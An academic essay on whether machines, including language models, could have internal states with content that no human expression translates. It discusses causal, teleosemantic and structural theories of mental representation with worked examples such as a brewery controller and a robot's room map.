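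Dretske's own solution is that a state gets its content during a learning period. If the first 400 activations happened during training with K present every time, and all 50 exceptions came later, the state would have developed to carry information about K. Fodor objected that there is no principled point at which a child stops learning a word. This is less of a problem for many machines, because their designers stop adjusting the network at a definite time. But Fodor also pointed out that a fox would have triggered the child's dog symbol if one had appeared during the lessons. Likewise, M would have activated the machine's state if it had appeared during training. So the training might just as well have tied the state to *K or M*, even though only Ks appeared. One could answer that the teacher meant to teach *dog*, but that would explain one content by another, and in the machine's case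 no teacher had K in mind.

Fodor's theory handles M more neatly. If M activates the state only because K does, and K's effect does not depend on M's, the state means *K*. The sensor faults are harder for the theory, because a short circuit could presumably activate the state whether or not K ever did, which would violate the second condition. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised this objection using the examples of drugs and microelectrodes, which can trigger almost any brain event directly. *Fodor'un Asimetrik Bağımlılık Teorisi*, a review of the theory, lists "wild causation" as one of three main challenges to it but argues that Fodor may be able to meet all three.

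The theory also has trouble if the machine cannot tell K from M. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals that people once could not tell apart and called "jade". If either had stopped triggering the thought of jade, the other would have stopped too, so each link depended on the other. The theory then implies that the thought meant neither mineral. The thought could not easily have meant *jade* either, because its link to jade in general would have failed along with its link to either mineral.

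Even when a system can distinguish K from M, something has to explain why one link depends on the other. Explaining this by saying that people mistake foxes for dogs assumes that the symbol already means *dog*. A better explanation would describe how the system works. For example, more data about an M might switch the state off, while more data about a K keeps it on. That would give some reason to call the responses to M mistakes, without requiring a human word for K. Other philosophers appeal to what the state has the function of indicating. No proposal for separating the causes that fix content from other causes has won general agreement.

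### Whether an alien property makes the problem worse

Hardly anyone would say that a child's word means *dog or fox at dusk* rather than *dog*, because *dog* is a familiar category. We have no such category for K, so it might seem that nothing could favour *K* over *K or M*.

A causal theorist should be slow to accept this contrast. Familiarity plays no part in Dretske's definition or Fodor's conditions, so if laws or learning can determine that one representation means *dog*, the same kind of fact can determine that another means *K*. Philosophers can test a theory on dogs because they already know what the answer should be, and they can reject a theory that gives *dog or fox*, but they have no independent answer against which to check a result for *K*.

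In the alien case, the grammar of a description does not show which property is basic, so it cannot be used to recognise a gerrymandered category. Someone whose language had a simple word, "Q", for anything that is K or M, but no word for K, would have to describe K as "Q but not M". With dogs, biology helps, because dogs have a common ancestry and many features that they do not share with foxes seen at dusk. A realist would need comparable facts about K, such as causal powers that Ks have and Ms lack. If there are none, it might be indeterminate whether the state means *K* or *K or M*.

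If the causal theories fail, an interpretationist can say that interpretation selects *dog* because it makes the best sense of the speaker, but that no human interpretation can select K. That would secure ordinary content but not alien content. The realist therefore needs to solve the disjunction problem more urgently than a philosopher who only wants to understand thoughts about dogs.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to the claim that large AI models converge on a single representation of reality as they grow. The evidence for this claim is that different models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Landau and Keren argue that such covariance cannot show what the models represent. They cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible chance correlations between a model's activity and a target property increases with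 the model's size. When Gröger's team corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared. A correlation between a state and K would therefore be weak evidence that the state represents K, unless there were also reason to think that a law connects them.

### Fodor and Lepore against charity

Davidson would object that a single state cannot have content without a background of mostly true beliefs. Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked this sort of view in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), one chapter of which they adapted as *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*. Their main target in the paper is Dennett, but much of the argument applies to anyone who makes charity a condition of having beliefs.

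Fodor and Lepore begin with the view that "John believes that it's raining" means roughly that John is in the state that would normally cause the speaker to say that it is raining. In their example, a three-year-old hears Smith talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction, a philosophical distinction between kinds of truth, and thinks that Smith must have beliefs about it that the child could not express. The child is probably right, but on this view the thought contradicts itself. Fodor and Lepore conclude that what one person can believe does not depend on what another can say. The example is persuasive, but the child may grow up and study philosophy, so the example supports only the milder kinds of alienness.

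They then ask whether charity could be part of the concept of belief. Suppose a state counts as a belief only if its owner's beliefs are mostly true. A creature might still have what they call "shmeliefs", which have the same roles in thought and action as beliefs, and the same truth conditions, but need not be mostly true. If the creature had untranslatable shmeliefs, Davidson's conclusion would only be about the word "belief". To avoid this, a defender of charity must show that no state can have truth conditions unless charity applies to it. Davidson tries to show this with his arguments about interpretation, but they rely on a contested inference from what an interpreter could discover to what exists.

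In his review for the London Review of Books, Fodor compared that step to assuming that the facts needed to explain the origin of the universe must be available to astronomers. Nobody assumes this, since some of those facts may be too distant or too deeply hidden. He saw no reason why the facts about meaning should have to be more accessible.

Dennett defended charity on different grounds, arguing that one cannot predict what a creature will do from its beliefs without assuming that it is rational. Fodor and Lepore replied that reliable laws are enough. People confidently predict that the moon will look larger near the horizon without knowing whether any rational inference produces the illusion. A chess player who always falls for knight forks is equally predictable, although his planning is poor. If such laws connect the states of an alien system, observers might predict its behaviour without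 first finding it rational. But Fodor and Lepore's examples describe the states in familiar terms, such as how big the moon looks. Observers would have to give an alien state a neutral label, and their predictions might then be no different from those an engineer makes about a machine whose states have no content.

### One alien concept on its own

Fodor's positive view is atomism. In their review of his later book on concepts, Stainton and Viger (2000) quote his claim that having one concept never requires having any other. Atomism follows naturally from a causal theory. *Reference and naturalism* explains that if the symbol "horse" gets its meaning only from its causal connection to horses, its meaning does not depend on that of any other symbol.

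Other concepts may help a thinker detect a property. The machine might detect K by combining states that represent temperature, age and air pressure. On an atomist view, these states help maintain the K-state's connection with K but are not part of its meaning, so different detectors could replace them without changing its content. A machine could therefore have an alien concept whether it shared thousands of its other concepts with people or none. Davidson's demand for a shared background would not be an objection to the concept itself, although a single concept is far from enough for a belief.

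One of Fodor and Lepore's arguments against holism starts from the fact that the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". If a word's meaning were its role in inference, the role of the phrase would have to come from the roles of its parts. It does not seem to, since someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous would infer danger from "brown cow" but need not infer it from "brown" or from "cow". Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, denies that this refutes holism, because facts about the whole language might determine which meaning a word has even if that meaning is not identical with the word's role in inference. The dispute about alien content is largely about what determines meaning, so atomism needs more support than this argument provides.

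An extreme holism would make untranslatable beliefs common. If the content of each belief depended on every other belief, two people who differed about anything would share no contents exactly, and neither could translate the other's beliefs perfectly. Pessin (*In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, 1995) accepts that holism has such problems in principle but holds that it can avoid them in practice. If he is right, an alien system's concepts might also be close enough to human ones for an approximate translation, even where no exact one exists.

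### Systems that know the world only through text

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a model trained only on text has the causal connections that these theories require. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this doubt in 2020 with a thought experiment, which Williams (2025) describes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies may look sensible, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" with one. Bender and Koller concluded that a model with access only to the form of language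 cannot learn what the words mean.

A causal theorist can reply that the octopus's internal states are connected to coconuts indirectly, because they depend on the word "coconut" and the islanders' use of that word depends on coconuts. Under the xerox principle, information passes along such chains, but only if every link is perfect. Williams points out that people constantly use words for things that are absent, past, imaginary or merely possible. If a coconut is nearby only one in ten times that someone writes "coconut", a state that tracks the word perfectly will accompany a nearby coconut only one time in ten. He looks instead to structural correspondences between a model's states and the world.

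Fodor's theory better handles the use of "coconut" in stories and plans. People use the word this way only because it is connected with actual coconuts, so these uses depend on that connection. But the theory has trouble with intermediate causes. If the connection between coconuts and the word broke, the word would still activate the octopus's state. If the word stopped activating the state, coconuts would no longer affect it either. By Fodor's conditions, then, the state seems to mean the word and not the fruit. The same argument would imply that human thoughts about dogs are about the retinal images they depend on, so it is hard to use against machines alone.

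Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. The researchers then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to identify from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein take such results as strong evidence that language models carry information about the world. But a list of Othello moves determines the position exactly, unlike a conversation about coconuts, which leaves open where the coconuts are. The researchers also had to know the position to train the probes, so they could not have used the same method to look for K.

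Others think that a model can refer to things by joining a chain of communication. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, compares this with the way people pick up a personal name from one another after a baptism. Søgaard argues that models get some of their meanings from such chains and others from internal models of the world. The chains are of little use for the question of alien content, because they pass on the meanings that human speakers already gave their words.

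But text can carry more information than its authors put into words. In one of Dretske's examples, Herman announces that he will not come to a party. His statement means only that, but it may also carry the information that he speaks English or that he dislikes the host. Similarly, an undiagnosed illness might change how people write before they notice any symptoms, and a model could become sensitive to the change. Dretske's definition does not require that the writers, or anyone else, have a concept of the property responsible.

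## Content fixed by function

Teleosemantics explains mistakes by appealing to functions. A heart that has stopped pumping blood still has the function of pumping it, and an internal state can likewise have the function of indicating something that is absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, most defenders hold that an item's function is whatever natural selection, or some similar process, favoured such items for doing. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise did not help ancestral animals survive, so it is only a side effect. A heart has its function whether or not anyone studies hearts, so a theory that derives content from function is a form of realism.

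Dretske came to hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he saw that a function can be hard to determine. Certain ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment that contains little oxygen. Someone with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. If the magnets' function is to indicate where oxygen is scarce, they have misrepresented the world, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Both descriptions seem fair, because the magnets helped the bacteria to find the sediment by responding to the field.

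### What the frog's signal means

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, two leading defenders of teleosemantics, disagree about such cases. The usual example is a frog. When something small, dark and moving, usually an insect, passes in front of the frog, a signal in its visual system makes it flick out its tongue.

Millikan looks at the signal's consumer, meaning whatever uses the signal. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains the idea with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and the others consume it, and the call is true when their response suits the circumstances. Inside the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. This system fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food where the tongue landed, so for Millikan the signal means *frog food there*. The signal need not have been right most of the time. A beaver's tail-slap can mean danger even if most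 slaps are false alarms, provided diving for cover has saved enough beavers.

Neander focuses on the system that produces the signal. On her view, as Collier summarises it in *Seeing Past Causes*, a simple state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. The signal therefore means *small, dark, moving thing*. Neander adds a condition to explain why it does not mean a pattern of light: the frog responds to the light as a means of responding to the thing, and not the other way round.

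If an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past the frog, the signal is false on Millikan's account and true on Neander's. The signal can still be false on Neander's account, as when a frog with a damaged thalamus tries to catch an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark.

Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together in the frog's habitat, natural selection could not distinguish them. The usual reply is that selection is a causal process, and an insect's dark color does not nourish a frog. But the reply does not settle the dispute between Millikan and Neander, because frogs got their food by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both properties helped to explain why the mechanism survived.

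Paul Pietroski invented a harder case for Millikan. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the sight of red, and climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. As a result they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf standing in front of it. Pietroski thought this absurd, since a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag. Neander's account gives the more natural answer, *red*. Millikan accepts the odd result, arguing that creatures must be able to represent properties they cannot sense, as a tortoise does if it thinks there is something nutritious ahead.

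If Millikan's theory is right, a machine could represent a condition that neither its sensors nor human senses detect directly, whereas Neander's theory requires the content of a simple state to be something the machine responds to.

### Functions from learning and design

Neural networks have no evolutionary ancestors, so if function came only from natural selection, a theory that fixes content by function would give their states no content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, allows several sources of function. He confines his theory to fairly simple processes, such as those that guide a reaching arm, and sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states.

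On this view, a system has to accomplish its task function, which is an outcome it produces robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. The outcome must also have the right history. Either natural selection favoured systems that produce it, feedback taught this system to produce it, or the outcome helped this organism stay alive. Shea's example of feedback is a child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres also acquires a task function, even though pressing the lever does not help it survive.

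Deliberate design can take the place of such a history. But a designed function depends on what the designer had in mind, so it cannot explain where content comes from in the first place. Design is also unlikely to produce alien content, since designers can hardly intend a state to indicate something they have no concept of.

Shea then asks which of a state's correlations explain how the system performs its task. He does not require Dretske's probability of 1. A state R carries information about a condition C if

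P(C | R) ≠ P(C),

provided that the correlation is not an accident. A state usually carries a great deal of information in this sense, and its content is the part that explains the system's success most directly. The frog's signal correlates with small black things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if one adds that small black things are often flies. The correlation with flies needs no such addition. Shea therefore sides with Millikan about the frog, and about the kimu too if they are simple enough.

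### Whether training is the right kind of selection

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to inputs, so as to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this is enough like natural selection to give the weights functions. They acknowledge that mutations are random, whereas training changes weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but they see no reason why this difference should matter to teleosemantics.

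Another difference is that natural selection works on a population, while training usually modifies a single network. Neander's 1991 definition of function in physiology refers to the fitness of an organism's ancestors, so a network does not meet it. But she meant it to describe how biologists use the term. Many defenders of teleosemantics also derive functions from learning, and a network in training is more like the clapping child than like a species.

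An item can also have what Millikan (1989) called a derived proper function, which it gets from the function of the device that produced it. An octopus's skin has the function of matching its surroundings, so the pattern it forms on a particular patch of sea floor has the function of matching that patch, even if no octopus has rested there before. A honeybee's dance at exactly 42.5 degrees to the vertical would signal other bees to fly at that angle to the sun, even if no bee had ever danced at that angle. A network's state could therefore have content even if it first occurs after training has ended.

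Training does not give a function to everything inside a network. Some states may persist only because they did no harm, and others may accompany success without contributing to it, as a heart's thumping accompanies its pumping of blood. Showing that a state has a function requires showing that its effects helped to reduce the loss.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that this would be enough. Training produces statistical encodings, which are states that compress regularities in data. Wu reserves a stronger notion of representation for states that can be wrong in a way that counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. The objection has some force against networks whose weights no longer change, since they may have no way to register that a state was wrong. But a frog that swallows a pellet may not register its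 mistake either. Wu's standard seems better suited to belief than to the simpler states that teleosemantics is mainly meant to explain.

### A controller tuned to an unfamiliar pattern

Suppose a brewery trains a network to look after a fermentation tank. The network receives readings from sixty sensors and gets a reward whenever a batch comes out unspoiled. One of its internal states, R, makes it slow the stirrer. K is a pattern in these readings that no human expression, simple or compound, stands for. When R is active, the network gets a reward in 90 per cent of the trials in which K holds and in 10 per cent of the others.

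If K holds in a proportion p of the trials in which R is active, the chance of a reward in those trials is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Suppose that leaving the stirrer alone earns a reward half the time, whether or not K holds. Slowing it is then worthwhile only if p is greater than 0.5, and the chance that slowing it earns a reward rises with p. Training will therefore tend to tune R to K, although nobody at the brewery has a concept of K. If p reaches 0.8, K holds in 800 out of 1,000 trials with R active, and 720 of those earn a reward. K is absent in the other 200, and 20 of those earn one.

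These numbers do not yet determine what R means, because they do not show why slowing the stirrer works. Suppose it works if and only if the yeast cells have become fragile. K has many causes, but it is a good sign of fragile cells. In 100 of the trials, R is then correct under one candidate content and incorrect under the other.

| Trials with R active | Number | If R means *K* | If R means *fragile cells* |
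|---|---|---|---|
| K, fragile cells | 720 | True | True |
| K, no fragile cells | 80 | True | False |
| No K, fragile cells | 20 | False | True |
| No K, no fragile cells | 180 | False | False |

On Neander's account, R's content is *K*, because training tuned the network to respond to that pattern. If a single condition in the tank caused the pattern, R would be about that condition instead. On Millikan's account, R's content is *fragile cells*, because the cells had to be fragile for slowing the stirrer to succeed. So R is false in 200 trials on Neander's account and in 260 on Millikan's.

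Shea's account agrees with Millikan's here. If K holds in 30 per cent of all trials, and the same percentages apply throughout, the cells are fragile in 34 per cent of all trials (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) but in 74 per cent of those with R active. R therefore carries information about fragile cells, and that information explains the unspoiled batches more directly than R's correlation with K does. The network detects fragile cells, which any brewer could describe, although it detects them in an alien way.

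Now suppose that no simpler condition lies behind the pattern. Slower stirring works because of the very combination of temperatures, pressures and acidity that makes up K. The 80 failures come from a sticking motor, and the 20 unexpected successes from luck. All three accounts then give the content *K*, and R is false in 200 trials.

On Neander's account, therefore, an alien sensitivity can be enough for alien content. On Millikan's and Shea's accounts, the condition that makes the action succeed must itself be alien. The brewery's staff may be unable to describe this condition even though the brewery chose the reward, because people can want unspoiled beer without knowing everything that spoils it.

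### Does stating the function express the content?

The second version of the brewery story is what the realist needs. R means *K* whether or not anyone has noticed, just as hearts had the function of pumping blood before anyone understood circulation. But someone who establishes what R has the function of indicating seems to have put its content into words. The argument runs as follows:

1. The content of a state is the condition that it has the function of indicating, or that its users need in order to succeed.
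2. To identify the state's function, a theorist must state that condition.
3. Therefore any theorist who identifies the function can express the content.

The second premise is ambiguous. An engineer might discover that R indicates whatever condition made slower stirring work during training. In one sense she has identified R's function, but her description does not have the same content as R. The description would have applied to a different condition if the tank had worked differently, and she could understand it without knowing which tanks were in condition K. Similarly, someone who speaks of "whatever is killing the fish" has not said what is killing them. The engineer could use her description to introduce a new word for the condition, but that would leave open whether the word means what R means.

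If the engineer instead examined the network, she could write a formula for exactly when R is active, since R's activity is calculated from sixty readings. That would not be a formula for K, because R is also active in 200 trials in which K is absent. She needs to know when R is correct, which requires understanding why slower stirring works. If she succeeds, she can state the content with a new expression, and K will have been alien only in the sense that nobody could express it before.

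The argument therefore shows that nobody could both identify a function fully, by stating its condition, and show that its content was untranslatable in principle. It does not show that people could identify every function. Davidson's argument about interpretation left a similar gap between what an interpreter could establish and what there is.

However, teleosemantics makes the severe kind of alienness harder to achieve. Its defenders generally offer theories of what a state refers to, not of how the thinker conceives of it, so, as on Fodor's theory, any human word that referred to K would have R's content. Shea's account also requires a content to figure in a causal explanation of success, which tends to exclude arbitrary combinations of properties. If K has effects of its own, people can investigate it by experiment, though they may never understand it.

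Teleosemantics also has difficulty with abstract subjects such as quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so their presence cannot explain why selection favoured one creature's responses over another's. A teleosemanticist may have to say that the thought of a quark is built up from simpler thoughts that do have suitable histories. The same would apply to an alien theory about matters that never affected a network's reward. Such a theory would presumably be untranslatable only if people could not express some of its simplest contents or the ways they combine.

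Even frogs may have contents that no existing word matches exactly. Shea finds nothing that settles whether the frog's signal means *fly* or *flying nutritious object*. Its content may be indeterminate between the two, or it may be a definite condition that English can only approximate. He uses "flyish" as a loose label. In the second case, the signal has no exact translation into ordinary English, but only because English draws distinctions that make no difference to the frog, so the mismatch is much less strange than what people imagine in an alien mind.

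### The effect of training on human writing

Training rewards a language model for predicting what people wrote. Human categories influence what people write, so states that track those categories should often improve the model's predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research by Abdou and colleagues (2021) on models trained only on text. The models' internal arrangement of colour words partly matched people's judgements about which colours look alike. On a functional theory, this match is to be expected if human distinctions between colours help to predict human sentences.

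But training rewards accurate prediction, not sharing the writers' concepts. If a regularity that no writer has noticed also helps predict the next word, training can favour a state that tracks it. Human text therefore makes familiar contents more likely without excluding alien ones. The brewery's network is under less pressure towards familiar contents, because nobody's choice of words affects whether the beer spoils, although people did select its sensors and its reward.

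### Swampman and the need for a history

Davidson introduced Swampman in 1987, in a passage that *On Swampkinds* (Millikan 1996) quotes. Lightning destroys Davidson's body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson denied that the replica could recognise his friends, since it had never met them, or that it meant or thought anything.

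Teleosemantics has the same consequence, because neither selection nor learning produced Swampman, so his parts have no functions. Many people find this very hard to believe. Dretske tried to weaken their confidence with another accident, in which a storm in a junkyard assembles a duplicate of his old car. The duplicate's fuel gauge does not move as the tank empties. The gauge never had a function, so it cannot be broken, though it is tempting to say that it is. Other defenders compare thought with water. A liquid that looked and tasted exactly like water would not be water if it were not H₂O, and Swampman's states might similarly resemble thoughts without being thoughts.

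Millikan argues that human beings form a kind through their common descent, so what is true of them need not be true of Swampman. Shea finds this incomplete. Swampman would fall off a cliff just like anyone else, so we need some reason to think content depends on history when falling does not.

Shea's own reason is that success and failure depend on history, at least in simple systems. He imagines two machines that form by accident. One reliably catches moving objects, and the other reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. The second has not failed at anything, because catching is not its function. But if feedback begins to train the first machine to catch, a dropped object becomes a failure, and a false representation can explain it. An accidental system could therefore acquire contents soon after it began to learn. Shea also leaves open whether a swamp human would have conscious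 thoughts from the start. As Landau and Keren point out, because learning can give a system contents, his theory is easier to apply to AI than one that requires biological evolution.

If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as the brewery's trained network, the accidental network would slow the stirrer on all the same occasions when connected to the same tank. On a historical theory, R would mean *K* in the trained network and nothing in the accidental one, at least until the accidental one had learned from some feedback. (A deliberate copy would be different, because it would exist partly as a result of the original's success.) Researchers could not tell from the weights alone which network had the alien content, and would also need to know how each one came about.

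Swampman is awkward for interpretationists as well. His behaviour supports the same interpretation as Davidson's did, so he would have Davidson's beliefs if fitting such an interpretation were enough for belief. Davidson avoided this result by requiring past encounters with the things that one's words and thoughts are about, though not a history of selection. This requirement is compatible with his claim that an interpreter could find out what any thinker believes, because he did not count Swampman as a thinker. But the interpreter must then know something about a subject's past, and Davidson could not reject teleosemantics merely for requiring a history.

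## Structural and mechanistic theories of content

Some realists think that internal states can represent the world in much the way a map does. A walker can use an accurate map regardless of who drew it or why, because its marks are arranged like the paths on the ground. On their view, a state similarly gets its content partly from its place in a pattern of relations that matches a pattern outside the system. Some of them add that this content need not depend on the system's history.

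### Matching patterns

A structural correspondence is a way of assigning things in the world to internal states that preserves a pattern of relations. Suppose V is a relation among the states, H is a relation among the things, and f is the assignment. The correspondence holds if, for any two states v and w,

V(v, w) if and only if H(f(v), f(w)).

V and H can be quite different relations. For example, a delivery robot might work in a clinic with four rooms in a row: a lobby, an office, a kitchen and a store. The robot might have four internal states, a, b, c and d, with some pairs linked so that activity in one tends to set off the other. We can assign a to the lobby, b to the office, c to the kitchen and d to the store.

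| Pair of states | Linked? | Rooms | Door between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | Yes | Lobby, office | Yes |
| a, c | No | Lobby, kitchen | No |
| a, d | No | Lobby, store | No |
| b, c | Yes | Office, kitchen | Yes |
| b, d | No | Office, store | No |
| c, d | Yes | Kitchen, store | Yes |

The links match the doors in all six rows. Without the door between the kitchen and the store, they would match in five, and the correspondence would be only approximate. The links also match the doors in all six rows if we reverse the assignment, so that a goes with the store and d with the lobby. Of the 24 ways to pair the four states with the four rooms, only these two give a complete match.

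### Newman's problem

In the 1920s Bertrand Russell held that people know the structure of the physical world but not its intrinsic character. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that people would then know almost nothing about it, because any collection with enough members has any given structure. Williams cites Newman's paper as an early statement of a worry about theories of representation.

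In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation. For example, we can define a relation H that holds between a teaspoon and the Moon, between the Moon and a tax return, between the tax return and the Eiffel Tower, and between no other pair. The robot's states then correspond to these four objects exactly as they do to the rooms. For any four objects, twelve relations would produce such a correspondence.

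If correspondence were enough for content, the robot's states would therefore represent nearly everything. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder 2023) calls this "massive indeterminacy". Excluding gerrymandered relations helps only a little, because four stations on a branch line, or four beads on a string, are naturally related and have the same pattern as the rooms.

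### Exploiting a correspondence

Most theorists conclude that a correspondence matters only if the system exploits it to succeed at some task. Williams divides this requirement in two. First, the system's processing must respond to the relation among the internal states. In Shea's example, neurons differ slightly in colour, and their hues may happen to mirror some relation in the environment, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the states match the particular things in question. Distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance mirror the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but this would not help explain how the frog gets food.

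The robot meets both requirements. It plans a journey by letting activity spread along the links from the state for its current room to the state for its destination, and then it drives through the rooms in that order. If an engineer added a link between a and c, the robot would try to go straight from the lobby to the kitchen and hit a wall. The doors in the clinic, unlike the beads and the Eiffel Tower, explain the robot's successes and failures. The reversed assignment doesn't explain them either, because the robot's camera activates a when the robot is in the lobby.

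The standard biological example is the rat's place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are each most active when the rat is in a certain location. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to excite one another, so relations among the cells correspond to distances between the places. Without these relations, each cell would be a mere detector. When a rat is resting or about to set off, the cells can fire in sequences that match possible routes, and in several models the rat's brain uses these sequences to find a short way to food.

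The evidence for this last step is incomplete. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto have questioned whether the rat's brain uses the sequences as stand-ins for routes. Lee and Calder accept that caution is reasonable, but take it as a reason to collect more evidence about rats, not as an objection to structural representation in general.

### Present organisation in place of history

*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski 2017) explains exploitation in causal terms. It relies on a theory of explanation in which a mechanism is a set of organised parts that together give a larger system some capacity, and a part's function is what it contributes to that capacity. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping is how it contributes to circulation, not because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping.

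Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if intervening to change X alone would, in some circumstances, change Y. In their example, X is the similarity between a rat's internal map and a maze, and Y is the rat's success at finding food there. They imagine an experimenter who distorts the links between place cells by a measured amount. If the rat is exploiting the similarity, its performance should fall in proportion.

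One might object that the experimenter has altered only the rat's brain, so success is caused by the brain's structure and not by its similarity to anything. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that altering the brain changes what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on the maze. If someone rebuilt the maze to fit the distorted map, the rat could find its food again. They don't claim that more similarity is always better, since a map that included every detail would take too long to use.

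They also use interventions to distinguish maps from detectors. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms, and its possible shapes correspond to possible temperatures. Suppose someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33°C resembled its shape at 17°C more than its shape at 34°C. The thermostat would still work, provided each shape switched the furnace correctly. The robot, by contrast, would get lost if someone scrambled its links.

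A system that formed by accident, like Swampman, could have such maps from its first moment. Jonny Lee defends a mechanistic approach to content in *Rise of the swamp creatures* (2021). According to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, Lee agrees with Gładziejewski and Miłkowski that on a realist account contents can be "causally relevant to the system". Alien content would then be easier to investigate than on a historical theory, because researchers would have to study a machine and its surroundings but not its origins.

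Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, doubts that a theory of content can leave out history so easily. His main targets are two theories that derive content from what a system is now disposed to do, but he thinks the problem is general. Consider a rat in a cage too small for it to move. If its actual circumstances determine what its map contributes, the map contributes nothing and has no content while the rat is confined. If we ask instead what the map would contribute in normal circumstances, we need to know which circumstances are normal. Hundertmark argues that they are most plausibly the ones in which everything works as designed, which for an animal means appealing to natural selection again.

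He thinks the most promising way out is to assign functions to types of system. The caged rat's map would then have its function because such maps help rats in general. But this makes it harder to see how Swampman could have contents, since he may not belong to a suitable type. The dilemma threatens the possibility of alien content less. A machine that is successfully controlling its surroundings would have content on either option, although on the first it might lose that content if it were unplugged.

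### When a state represents and what it represents

Defenders of structural and mechanistic theories have offered them both as rivals to causal and functional theories of content and as accounts of when a state counts as a representation at all. Lee and Calder distinguish the question of why a state is about anything from the question of why it is about one thing rather than another.

Gładziejewski's *Explaining cognitive phenomena with internal representations* (2015) addresses the first question by setting out conditions under which a mechanistic explanation is genuinely representational. As Lee and Calder list them, the internal structure must correspond to something relevant to the task and guide action because of that correspondence. The system must also be able to use the structure when its target is absent, as in planning, and to detect mismatches between the two. These conditions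 can be combined with another theory of what the structure is about. Piccinini and a co-author similarly argue that theories of content apply to far too many things unless a theory of the functional role of representations limits them.

Other philosophers hold that the task fixes the content. The content is roughly the condition that must hold for the system to succeed by using the structure as it does, and the target is whatever the system is applying the structure to. After the builder bricks up the door, the robot's map still has the content that a door joins the kitchen and the store, but its target is the clinic as it now stands, so the map is wrong about that pair of rooms. A rat may make a similar error by applying a map of one maze to another.

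If structure only determines which states are representations, the argument for alien content still depends on causes or selection. But if the task fixes content, content can also be alien in a new way, because a machine's success at the task might depend on a pattern of relations that people have no words for.

The entrance requirement is controversial. Artiga (2026) describes the appeal to structural representations as a reply to critics who say that theories of representation are too liberal. But Marco Facchin has argued that some detectors satisfy all of Gładziejewski's conditions. Lee and Calder suggest that detectors and maps may differ only in degree. If so, a rich internal map would be a clearer example of representation than the single state in the brewery's network, and the boundary would be vague.

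Some philosophers also object to tying representation to success. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) imagines someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto but always lines up its compass rose the wrong way round. She reliably gets lost, but she still has a map. Yetman therefore asks whether a state enables robust behaviour related to some feature of the world, even if that behaviour fails. This is a sensible precaution with unfamiliar machines, because an observer who looked only for success could overlook a representation that the machine was using badly.

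### Colour, space and time in language models

Structural theories may provide a reply to the octopus argument, because a language model's states might mirror relations among things it never encounters. Researchers have found many such correspondences. In models trained on text, "country", "town" and "city" tend to produce one cluster of similar patterns of activity, and "income", "payment" and "costs" another. In an early model, subtracting the pattern for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the pattern for "queen".

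Williams asks whether any of these correspondences gives the models contents about the world. For colour, he relies on Abdou's team, who found a modest match between the activity that colour words produced in three models and CIELAB, a scheme that places colours in a three-dimensional space. For space and time, he uses work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, whose probes could recover the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's internal activity. Along certain dimensions, the activity for an event fell between the activity for earlier events and the activity for later ones.

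None of this is enough, because the structure of language partly mirrors the structure of the world. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect how the colours are related, a model could exploit the statistics of colour words alone and match the colours themselves only as a side effect.

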